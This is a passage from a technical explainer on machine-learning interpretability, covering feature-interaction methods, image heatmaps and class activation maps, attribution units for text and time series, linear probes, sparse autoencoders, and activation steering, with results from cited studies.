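*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) introduced iBreakDown, which fixes features at their observed values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. In one example, a random forest gives a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic a 96% chance of survival. Fixing his class lowers the predicted chance by 7 percentage points if it is done before fixing his age, but raises it by 48 points if it is done after. iBreakDown looks for pairs of features whose effects depend on the order in this way, and reports each pair as one contribution.

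They applied it to four models on each of 28 datasets, with 50 predictions per model. One of the four was gradient boosting with trees that split only once. Each such tree uses a single feature, so their sum has no interactions. Even so, iBreakDown reported interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations of these models, or 15%. The figures were 33% and 46% for boosting with deeper trees and 51% for random forests. (The paper gives an overall share of about 71%, but the counts in its tables come to 36%.)

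Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the false interactions to correlated features, but they don't test this. Correlation would be enough to produce them if iBreakDown used conditional sampling, as with the −1.8 for x1 and x4. But their algorithm appears to use marginal sampling, since it overwrites the feature's column in every row. Under marginal sampling, correlation can't create an interaction in an additive model. On their spam dataset, all 50 explanations of the additive model contained at least four interactions, while explanations of a boosted model with slightly deeper trees, using the same correlated features, contained none.

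The probability scale is a more likely cause. Boosted classifiers are additive in log-odds, not in probability. If two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both, an interaction of −0.28 on the probability scale. iBreakDown also has no minimum size for an interaction, so it reports a pair whenever the interaction is larger than either feature's own contribution, even if all three are negligible.

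Later methods such as GADGET and DIP have safeguards against false interactions. For a classifier, the analyst should also repeat the calculation in log-odds and check whether the interaction remains.

### When to fit a model with explicit pair terms

For tabular data, it may be easier to fit a model whose interactions are visible from the start:

f(x) = c + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

The second sum covers only selected pairs. InterpretML, a Python library, fits the single-feature curves first, ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and adds the highest-ranked ones. The reader sees a curve for each feature and a heatmap for each selected pair. In the four-feature example, a line for x1 and a heatmap for x2 and x3 reproduce the whole function.

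Choosing the pairs is harder when the data has few rows. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes the pairs from TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tables. On synthetic data with 15 features, 400 training rows and at most three true terms, TabPFN captured the interactions more accurately than the other methods tested.

The number of interacting pairs matters as well as their accuracy. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) considers the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction whatever values the others take. Finding this set is computationally hard in general, even if each term in the model involves only a few features. It is tractable if the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups. Pairs that share a feature merge into larger groups, so a model with a few separate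 pairs is easier to explain than one with a long chain of overlapping pairs.

Someone who is free to choose the model should train both kinds and compare their errors on held-out data. If the pair model is about as accurate, it is the better choice, because its curves and heatmaps show exactly what it computes. Dependence between features still needs care, since the model can divide an effect between two nearly identical features in many ways.

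An analyst can explain decisions a black box has already made by training a pair model to imitate its predictions and reporting the share of their variance that the pair model reproduces. A model trained to replace the black box wouldn't explain those decisions. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, found that explanations with interactions tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but that the machine learning practitioners in their user study worked better with the additive ones. The alternatives included large decision trees, which are harder to read than a few heatmaps, so it makes sense to show the single-feature curves first and add only the pairs that noticeably improve the match.

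Pair terms are much less useful for raw text and images. The tenth word or the pixel in the top corner means something different in each input, and a phrase or an object usually involves more than two words or pixels. For text and images, explaining the black box one input at a time is usually the only practical option.

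## Choosing what to explain in images, text and time series

A single pixel, piece of a word or time step usually means little by itself, unlike most columns in a table, such as age or income. Anyone explaining a model of images, text or time series therefore has to choose the unit each score refers to, such as a region, a phrase or a frequency. This choice determines which relationships the explanation can show.

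A unit's score combines the effects of everything inside it. In the four-feature example at x = (1, 2, 1, 1), treating x2 and x3 as one unit gives that unit a contribution of 2, which is the product's whole effect. But you can't tell from the score whether it came from a product or from two separate effects.

Units can also be too small. Neighbouring pixels or time steps are often nearly identical, so removing one pixel from a photograph of a cat hardly changes the prediction, even if the model relies on the cat.

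### What a heatmap of an image leaves out

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels to score. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that such maps tend to be noisy. Grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments leaves a few dozen regions, which LIME or Shapley values can score. But if one segment contains both a dog's ear and part of a sofa, its score doesn't show how much each contributed to the prediction.

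Heatmaps are the most common way to show which regions of an image mattered, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). They don't show which property of a region the model used. If a heatmap for "zebra" covers the animal, the model may have used the stripes, the outline or the colours. Removing the region doesn't show which, because it removes all three.

Heatmaps also don't show relations between objects. Suppose one model checks whether a cup is to the left of a plate, and another only checks whether both are present. Removing either object changes both models' outputs, so their heatmaps can be identical. Swapping the two objects would change only the first model's output.

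To find out which property mattered, the analyst can use a named concept, such as "striped" or "left of", as the unit of explanation. The score is then the change in the output when an edit changes only that concept. This method tests only concepts the analyst thinks of, and editing one property without affecting others is often hard. The analyst can instead look for concepts in the network's internal variables.

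*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) shows why varying a property helps. It mapped which part of a picture an image-generating network linked to the word "carrot". With the prompt "an orange carrot", the map covered the carrot, but with "a purple carrot", it moved to an aubergine. Comparing the two maps shows that colour determined the match, which neither map shows alone. The network made the same kind of error with shape and material.

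Some properties have no particular location in the input. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), heatmaps of rainforest in satellite images picked out rivers and the edges of water, but heatmaps of deserts were much harder to interpret. If a model recognises a desert by a colour and texture that are the same across the whole image, a heatmap of where it found them isn't useful.

### Class activation maps

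Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of small grids called channels. A channel records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Class activation maps combine these channels into a heatmap. The most popular version, Grad-CAM, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in every channel.
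2. Average the gradients within each channel k to get its weight wk.
3. Add up the channels, multiplied by their weights, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, the map is ReLU(Σk wk·Ak), where Ak is channel k, wk is its weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the channels are added together, the map can't show whether a channel for stripes or one for outlines mattered. Setting negative totals to zero also hides regions that count against the class.

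Resolution is a further limit. For a 224 × 224 image, the last layer is typically 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth edges in the enlarged heatmap come from interpolation. Such a map might locate a mole on a patient's skin, but it can't show whether the mole's border is irregular. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class.

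RefineCAM, a method by Domeniconi and colleagues, multiplies an early layer's map by the maps from all the later layers it uses, so a pixel stays bright only if every layer highlights it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised the average score of one method, Grad-CAM++, from 0.37 to 0.51 for a ResNet18 network, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for a Swin-Tiny network. These figures compare RefineCAM with unrefined maps from the earliest layer, not with the usual last-layer map. The score also partly rewards maps that highlight less of the image, which multiplication tends to produce. If one layer's map misses an important region, RefineCAM can't restore it.

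### Does the heatmap reflect what the model learned?

In a famous 2019 study, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a classifier of horses and cars had learned to rely on a photographer's watermark, which the heatmap highlighted. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a heatmap shows that the model relies on the watermark or only that the watermark is conspicuous.

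The experiment used three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on five random splits of each version, with five random starting points per split.

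The confounded models did learn to use the watermark. Their average AUC was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced models scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then explained every model's predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark. They used five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image.

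This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever data the model was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of confounded or balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the model, also highlighted the watermark.

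Next, they reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the models. The photographs looked the same and the models were as accurate as before. But according to Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced models. In a separate experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whatever the model had learned about brightness.

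The usual zero baseline can explain part of this for integrated gradients. Zero normally means black, which favours a bright watermark, but after the reversal it means white.

The results don't show that the heatmaps are independent of the model. Models trained without watermarks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their outputs and some importance was appropriate. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute value of each pixel's score. If a model's positive and negative responses to the watermark cancel, the watermark has no net effect, but its absolute scores can still be large. The study covers only one type of network, with default settings for every method.

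An explanation that highlights a watermark is poor evidence that the model has learned to use it. An engineer who suspects this should treat the whole watermark as a single feature, paste it onto clean photographs, and measure how much the predictions change.

### Do realistic replacements help?

A zero baseline is also unrealistic, since photographs are rarely all black and the darkened images on the way to that baseline are unlike the training data. To keep every intermediate image plausible, some researchers have used generative models that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Running such a model backwards from a photograph gives a noise image and a curved path between the two. Integrated gradients can then add up the slopes along that path.

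Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, note that this changes both the path and the baseline. The baseline determines the total to explain, while the path affects only how that total is divided among pixels, and only if the model has interactions. To separate the two effects, they compared generated paths with simpler alternatives on three image datasets and two classifiers.

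The table shows averages for two of their nine measures. The deletion score is the average predicted probability of the correct class as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same average as pixels are added in that order, so higher is better.

| Baseline and path | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight path | 0.264 | 0.277 |
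| Noise from a diffusion model, generated path | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Noise from a flow-matching model, generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One plain random noise image, straight path | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 plain noise images, straight paths | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Both generators beat the black image, but plain noise, which needs no generator, did slightly better. Straightening the diffusion model's paths while keeping their end points improved most results. For the flow-matching model, straightening helped in 10 of 48 tests, hurt in 13 and made no detectable difference in 25. Shuffling the generated noise images among photographs improved (lowered) the deletion score in all 12 settings, so matching each photograph with its own noise image didn't help.

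The last row is not a fair comparison with the generators because it uses 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single path. The scores come from filling removed pixels with an average colour, so they don't measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of a realistic edit. But they suggest that moving away from a black baseline caused most of the improvement attributed to generative paths.

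A related method, which Kavak and Wachinger did not test, cuts out a region and fills the hole with generated content. This is a form of conditional sampling and has the same weakness. If the generator replaces a dog's head with another dog's head because the body is still visible, the prediction will barely change and the head will seem unimportant. Generated content is suitable for testing what the model would predict if the object were absent, provided someone checks that the object is gone.

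### Words, phrases and references

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DePass* (2025) gives the example of "Catalonia", which one model splits into "Catal" and "onia". If a method's scores add up to the model's output, adding the scores of the pieces gives a score for the word. With Shapley values, this sum can differ from the score the word would get as a single unit, because the two calculations divide interactions with other words differently.

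Negation needs a unit larger than a word. Suppose a sentiment model gives "good" a score of +1 and "not good" a score of −1, and gives 0 to "not" alone and to an empty text. Explanations of "not good" then differ as follows:

| Method | "not" | "good" | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | −1 | no score |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | no score |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
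| Phrase as one unit | no score | no score | −1 |

The Shapley value of "good" is zero because its effects with and without "not" cancel. Only the third row shows that "good" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives a real example from a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Most methods ranked isolated tokens such as "positive" in their top 10%, while the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, highlighted the whole phrase. This single example, chosen by the method's developers, illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

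Deleting words can also change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. Removing "not" from "The plot is not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "good" instead leaves the fragment "The plot is not", and the model's output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing word. Deleting whole clauses or sentences causes fewer such problems.

However, removing a larger unit takes out more text, so larger units can seem more important just because they are longer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. To account for length, it adjusted the number of tokens each kind of explanation covered and included random selections of similar length as a control.

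Deleting words reveals little about the effect of word order, because the remaining words keep their sequence. A score for each word in "dog bites man" doesn't show that swapping "dog" and "man" would change the meaning. *OrdShap* (2025) also reorders the input and gives each unit separate scores for its content and its position. Reordering barely changed the output of a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, so the model could apparently do this regardless of sentence order.

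A reference to an earlier word is a relation between two places in the text. In "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", the next word should be "Anna", because the second "Tom" repeats a name. A high score for the second "Tom" wouldn't show that the repetition mattered. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compared sentences of this kind with controls in which no name repeats. It traced contributions through the network and found that the second mention suppressed the model's prediction of that name.

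Methods that score each token by itself miss such links. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each earlier token, to estimate the effect of deleting text. This is much faster than rerunning the model for every deletion, but the paper acknowledges that the method ignores interactions between tokens. To find out how a model computes a negation, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) used methods that work inside the network.

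### Segments and lags in time series

The information in a time series is often spread over many steps (*TimeSliver*, 2026), so explan methods commonly score segments of consecutive steps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the algorithm that chose them, and segments of equal length usually worked at least as well as more elaborate divisions.

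They also recommend dividing a segment's score by its length before comparing individual time steps. If a segment of 50 steps scores 2 and one of 5 steps scores 1, their scores per step are 0.04 and 0.2. Some evaluations instead copy each segment's full score to all its steps, which would rank the longer segment's steps first.

Other methods choose segments by their content. *ShapeX* (2025) learns characteristic shapes from the training data and computes Shapley values for the parts of a series that match them. For series with several variables, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups related variables as well as time steps. When its developers changed the background data ten times, its scores were consistently stable, while KernelSHAP's varied most. Larger units average out some of this variation, but stable scores can still be wrong.

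For forecasts, people often want to know the lag, meaning how far back the useful values lie. This is difficult because a series usually correlates with its own past at many lags. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) tests for this with a series in which the true lags are known:

x(t) = 0.6·x(t − 3) + 0.25·x(t − 12) + noise

The formula implies that each value has a correlation of 0.59 with the value 6 steps back and 0.57 with the value 12 steps back. Ranking lags by correlation would therefore put lag 6 above lag 12, even though only lag 12 is in the formula. An explanation of a model that has learned the formula should credit only lags 3 and 12.

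*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard attributions confuse direct effects with those that pass through a later time step. Its results support only part of this claim. In its first test, x2 depends on x1 plus noise, and the model uses only x2. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP (a version of SHAP for sequences) and all four gradient methods correctly gave x1 a score of zero. Only ShapTime clearly failed, giving x1 a score of 1.27. TS-MULE gave it 0.01, which the paper also counts as a failure.

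In the second test, x2 equals exactly δ·x1, and the model is βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1), where β, γ and δ are constants. The term in brackets is zero for all real data, yet all eight methods gave x1 a non-zero score. As before, whether this is an error depends on whether the question is about real data or about changing one input alone. For questions about real data, the paper describes FIT and WinIT as among the most promising existing methods. Both use a trained generator for conditional sampling.

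A forecast for several future steps needs a separate explanation for each step, because the useful lags may differ. *NVExplain* (2026) draws a grid with lags on one axis and future steps on the other. On weather data, its grid was much smoother than TimeSHAP's, which makes it easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

### Why time steps hide a rhythm

Suppose a model measures the strength of a 1 Hz rhythm in a 500-step recording by multiplying the recording by a 1 Hz wave and averaging the result. If the recording is that same wave, each time step contributes at most 0.4% of the output, so a heatmap over time shows only faint bumps at every peak and trough. If the explanation assigns contributions to frequencies instead, the 1 Hz component accounts for the whole output.

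Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrate this with a small network that they built by hand to separate waves near 1 Hz from waves near 4 Hz. Integrated gradients over time highlighted steps periodically in both cases, without making it clear what the network had detected. Their own method, cross-domain integrated gradients, assigned the output to the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component. It works as follows:

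1. Convert the series x into components z = T(x). For frequencies, T is the Fourier transform, which writes the series as a sum of waves.
2. Define a new function, f(T⁻¹(z)), that converts the components back into a series and runs the original model on it.
3. Apply integrated gradients to this function, from the baseline's components to those of the input.

The model needs no retraining, and the scores still add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the input and the baseline. The transform must be differentiable and reversible.

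Kechris and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. For one recording, the estimate was off by less than 1 beat per minute, and the explanation highlighted the heart's frequency and its double. For another, the estimate was off by about 27 beats, and the explanation highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps. The gap is partly due to a heartbeat concentrating most of its signal in a few frequencies. The result therefore shows that frequency is a better unit for this task, but it doesn't show that the scores for time steps were wrong.

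Other transforms suit other questions. Kechris and colleagues split an artificial series into a trend and a seasonal pattern to find out why a forecasting model did worse over a long horizon. The trend's contribution to the long-range forecast was 21% too small, while the seasonal contribution was off by only 5%. They warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a clear but misleading explanation.

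For models without gradients, *FreqRISE* (2024) removes random sets of frequencies and scores each frequency by the average predicted probability when that frequency is kept. *FreqLens* (2026) instead builds a forecasting model whose predictions split into learned frequencies and a remainder. The learned frequencies accounted for about 60% of the prediction on weather and traffic data. On electricity data they accounted for 98%, but the model's error was more than four times that of a competing model, so a forecast that is easy to explain can still be inaccurate.

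### When one view of a series is not enough

A model can use both a short shape and a frequency in the same time series. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, trained networks on artificial series that each contained either a distinctive short shape or a distinctive frequency, then tested them on series with one or both. In one example with both, the heatmap over time showed the shape and the heatmap over frequencies showed the frequency, so either heatmap alone would have missed part of what the model used.

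Rezaei and colleagues detect such cases using the uncertainty principle from signal processing. If a series of N steps is non-zero at Nt time steps and Nf frequencies, then Nt × Nf ≥ N. In a series of 500 steps, for example, a pattern confined to 10 steps must contain at least 50 frequencies, so an explanation that highlights 10 time steps and another that highlights 5 frequencies can't be describing the same pattern. In practice, they use a version of the rule that tolerates small non-zero scores elsewhere.

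With a ResNet, integrated gradients broke the rule in 95% of electricity forecasts and 58% of traffic forecasts, but in at most 1% of the medical recordings. Breaking the rule shows that the two heatmaps highlight different things, but they may differ even when the rule holds. With one simpler network, hardly any heatmaps broke the rule even when both patterns were present, apparently because the rhythm dominated both views.

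LIME violated the rule almost everywhere because it keeps only a few units regardless of the model's behavior. For a pure rhythm, it highlights a few time steps, which look like a brief event. Averaging 100 runs of LIME with different random seeds restored the whole wave.

Many tests of time-series explanations would not reveal such problems. Ismail and colleagues published an influential benchmark with artificial series in 2020, and newer tools such as *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) place a distinctive pattern in a known time window. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses only such localised patterns to keep its experiment simple. A method can do well on these tests and still miss a rhythm that runs through the whole series.

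### Matching the unit to the relationship

| Data | Relationship sought | Suitable unit and method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Which region matters | Segments with Shapley values, or a class activation map | The map is too coarse, or highlights whatever is conspicuous |
| Image | Colour, shape or texture | A named property, tested by editing the image | The edit also changes something else |
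| Image | Relation between objects | A pair of objects, tested by moving or swapping them | A heatmap covers both objects but not their relation |
| Text | Negation | A phrase, or a pair of words with an interaction score | The credit goes to an isolated word such as "positive" |
| Text | Word order | Position, tested by reordering | Deleting words leaves the order of the rest unchanged |
| Text | Reference to an earlier word | A pair of mentions, compared with a text without the repetition | A score for one word hides the link |
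| Time series | Brief event | Segments of equal length with Shapley values | Long segments seem too important if scores ignore length |
| Time series | Lag | Time steps, with plausible replacement values | Correlated steps get credit for one another |
| Time series | Trend or season | Components from a decomposition, with cross-domain integrated gradients | A poor decomposition gives a clear but misleading result |
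| Time series | Rhythm | Frequencies, with cross-domain integrated gradients or FreqRISE | A frequency map alone misses a brief event |

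## Explaining a network through its internal variables

A heatmap that covers a zebra doesn't show whether the model used the stripes or the outline, but the network's intermediate calculations might. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations. An analyst can find out what information the activations hold, attribute the output to them, or change them and rerun the rest of the network.

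Unlike a column for age or income, an activation comes without a label, and the network may not store a quantity in any single activation. Suppose a network computes the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3, through three activations: h1 = x1, h2 = x2 + x3 and h3 = x2 − x3. The remaining layers then compute

f = 2h1 + h2²/4 − h3²/4

No single activation equals x2, but x2 = (h2 + h3)/2. The formula is also additive in the activations, so their single-variable effects reproduce all of the variance, while those of the input features reproduce 80%. So whether a model has an interaction depends on which variables the analyst uses to describe it.

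### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can predict some known quantity:

1. Run the network on many labelled inputs, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Leave the network as it is, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. For a number, the fit minimises squared error. For a category, it is usually a logistic regression.
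3. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of new inputs.

Probes on the three activations above would give these results:

| Quantity | Share of variance the probe recovers | Does the output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1 | Yes |
| x4 | 0.81 | No |
| x2·x3 | 0 | Yes |

The network discards x4 in its first layer, but the probe still predicts x4 well because it correlates with x1. The product x2·x3 is half of what the network computes, yet a linear probe at this layer completely fails to predict it. A more flexible probe would predict the product, but only by doing the multiplication itself.

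Language models also hold information that they don't use for a given task. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, arranges the days of the week in a circle in its activations. They then gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got 8 right, about as many as the 7 expected from guessing, so it apparently can't use the circle to do this arithmetic.

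A probe can also succeed by memorising. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe with that many weights has a 50% chance of perfectly separating about 1,500 examples with random labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The analyst gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe for parts of speech scores 95% and its control scores 90%, most of its success could come from memorising each word's label. A control score near chance makes the 95% more convincing, but it doesn't show that the network uses parts of speech.

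A second check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they analyze a network's activations.

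### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the analyst has labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for meaningful directions without labels, by rebuilding each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. It computes

z = ReLU(W·h)

and chooses W and D to minimise, over many inputs,

‖h − D·z‖² + λ·R(z)

Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and each entry of z is the strength of the corresponding direction for the current input. Researchers call these entries SAE features. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and R(z) penalises active features, for example by adding up their strengths. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features. The dictionary is much larger than the list of activations. For example, one SAE for GPT-2 Small has 32,768 features for 768 activations. Analysts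 usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The penalty assumes that the network represents each concept as a separate direction and that few concepts are active at once. A network that arranges the days of the week in a circle breaks this assumption. An SAE could describe the circle with four directions (right, left, up and down), but most days would then need two active features. With seven directions, one per day, each day needs only one active feature, so the penalty favours seven features. Someone who read the features' labels would learn that the network represents each day, but not that it places Monday next to Tuesday.

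Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping SAE features with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and plotting the result. They also ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how poorly they split into simpler parts. The weekday group came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, "very early on Tuesday" fell on the Monday side of Tuesday and "very late on Tuesday" on the Wednesday side, a continuity that seven unrelated labels would not capture.

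Grouping features by similar directions doesn't always work. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the curved structures that represent concepts such as weekdays, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. All five types of SAE they tested spread these structures over more features than their dimensions required. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Similarity between directions failed to identify which features belonged together. Statistics on which features tended to be active together, or tended not to be, worked better.

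The result also depends on how many features the analyst allows to be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles and spheres, and trained SAEs on them. A compact group of features covered each shape best when the limit was about four. Unrelated shapes shared features when the limit was lower, and many redundant features covered each shape when it was higher. Several dictionaries can describe the same curve equally well, which may also explain why retraining an SAE can produce different features.

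### Changing the activations

To find out whether the network uses something, the analyst has to change it and run the remaining layers. There are three common ways:

- **Ablation** sets an activation or SAE feature to zero, or to its average.
- **Steering** adds a chosen direction v to the activations, so h becomes h + αv, where α is the strength.
- **Patching** replaces some activations with those from another input, such as the same sentence with a different weekday.

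The analyst then measures the change in the output, often as a difference in logits, the scores that the model converts to probabilities.

Engels and colleagues used a form of patching to test the weekday circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the 49 prompts correctly:

1. Record the activations at the weekday's position in each prompt, and keep the five directions in which they vary most.
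2. Number the days a = 0 to 6, and fit a linear probe that maps the five values to the point (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).
3. Move the activations to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from the other prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five directions, but that replacement left the rest of the original day's activations in place. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to set the day when everything else is set to its average, but not that the model relies only on the circle in an ordinary run.

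A null result can also depend on the change made. In layers 15 to 17, the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt, so later changes at the weekday's position have little effect. Someone who intervened at that position only in layer 20 would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the day. Ablation can also miss redundant parts, just as occlusion missed both alarms when either alone was enough.

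Steering with a single SAE feature can fail on a curved structure. If you add Tuesday's direction at full strength to Monday's point on the circle, the result lies in a direction halfway between the two days but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either day, where no day lies. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with one feature is often unreliable.

The effect of steering also depends on the input, so averaging over inputs can hide it, as partial dependence hides the effect of x2 in the four-feature example. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary between prompts and sometimes go against the intended direction.

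Almost any large push will disturb a network, so the analyst should compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. With 768 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a random push barely moves the activations along the chosen direction. If a random push changes the output nearly as much as the chosen one, the effect comes from the disturbance and is little evidence about the concept. Directions from other SAE features make a stricter comparison, because activations normally vary much more along some directions than others.

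### SHAP on SAE features

Testing thousands of SAE features by intervention is slow, so it would help if attributions could predict the results. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), using GPT-2 Small and short film reviews. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict a review's sentiment from SAE features at layer 7, then used SHAP to explain both classifiers. To measure the features' actual effects, they steered each one and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful").

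They compared the scores and the effects for 116 features, chosen because they had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. The table gives the rank correlations. "Size" ignores plus and minus signs, while "direction" includes them.

| Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
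| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28 for size and 0.41 for direction were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore weakly indicated which features had large effects but not whether they made "wonderful" more or less likely. The simple probe weights indicated direction much better.

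SHAP failed on direction largely because of how the study averaged the scores. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is due to chance and its sign is nearly random. SHAP values for the small neural network cancel in the same way. The scale of the features may also explain some of the correlation in size, because features with larger activations tend to have larger chance differences, and the study gave them larger pushes.

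Scores for single reviews avoid this cancellation. On 100 reviews, counting only active features, the correlation with the direction of ablation effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are better than those for the averaged scores but still low. One likely reason is that SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A classifier can use any feature associated with sentiment, including ones that don't influence GPT-2's choice between two words, so even an exact attribution for the probe can be wrong about GPT-2.

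Agreement between methods didn't help identify the right features either. For the small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a method based on single gradients correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, none of the correlations with measured effects was statistically significant after correction. The study covers one small model, one layer and one pair of words, so the exact figures may not apply to other cases.

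Probe weights do not reliably predict the effect of an intervention. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), regression coefficients for SAE features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering, and in four settings they had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. Among 380 cases chosen for their large coefficients, the paper's own attribution method had the right sign in all of them when the steering push was two or five standard deviations, and in 379 when it was ten. Attributions can therefore predict the direction of an intervention's effect on SAE features, but the analyst has to check the particular method against real interventions.

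### Neurons or learned directions

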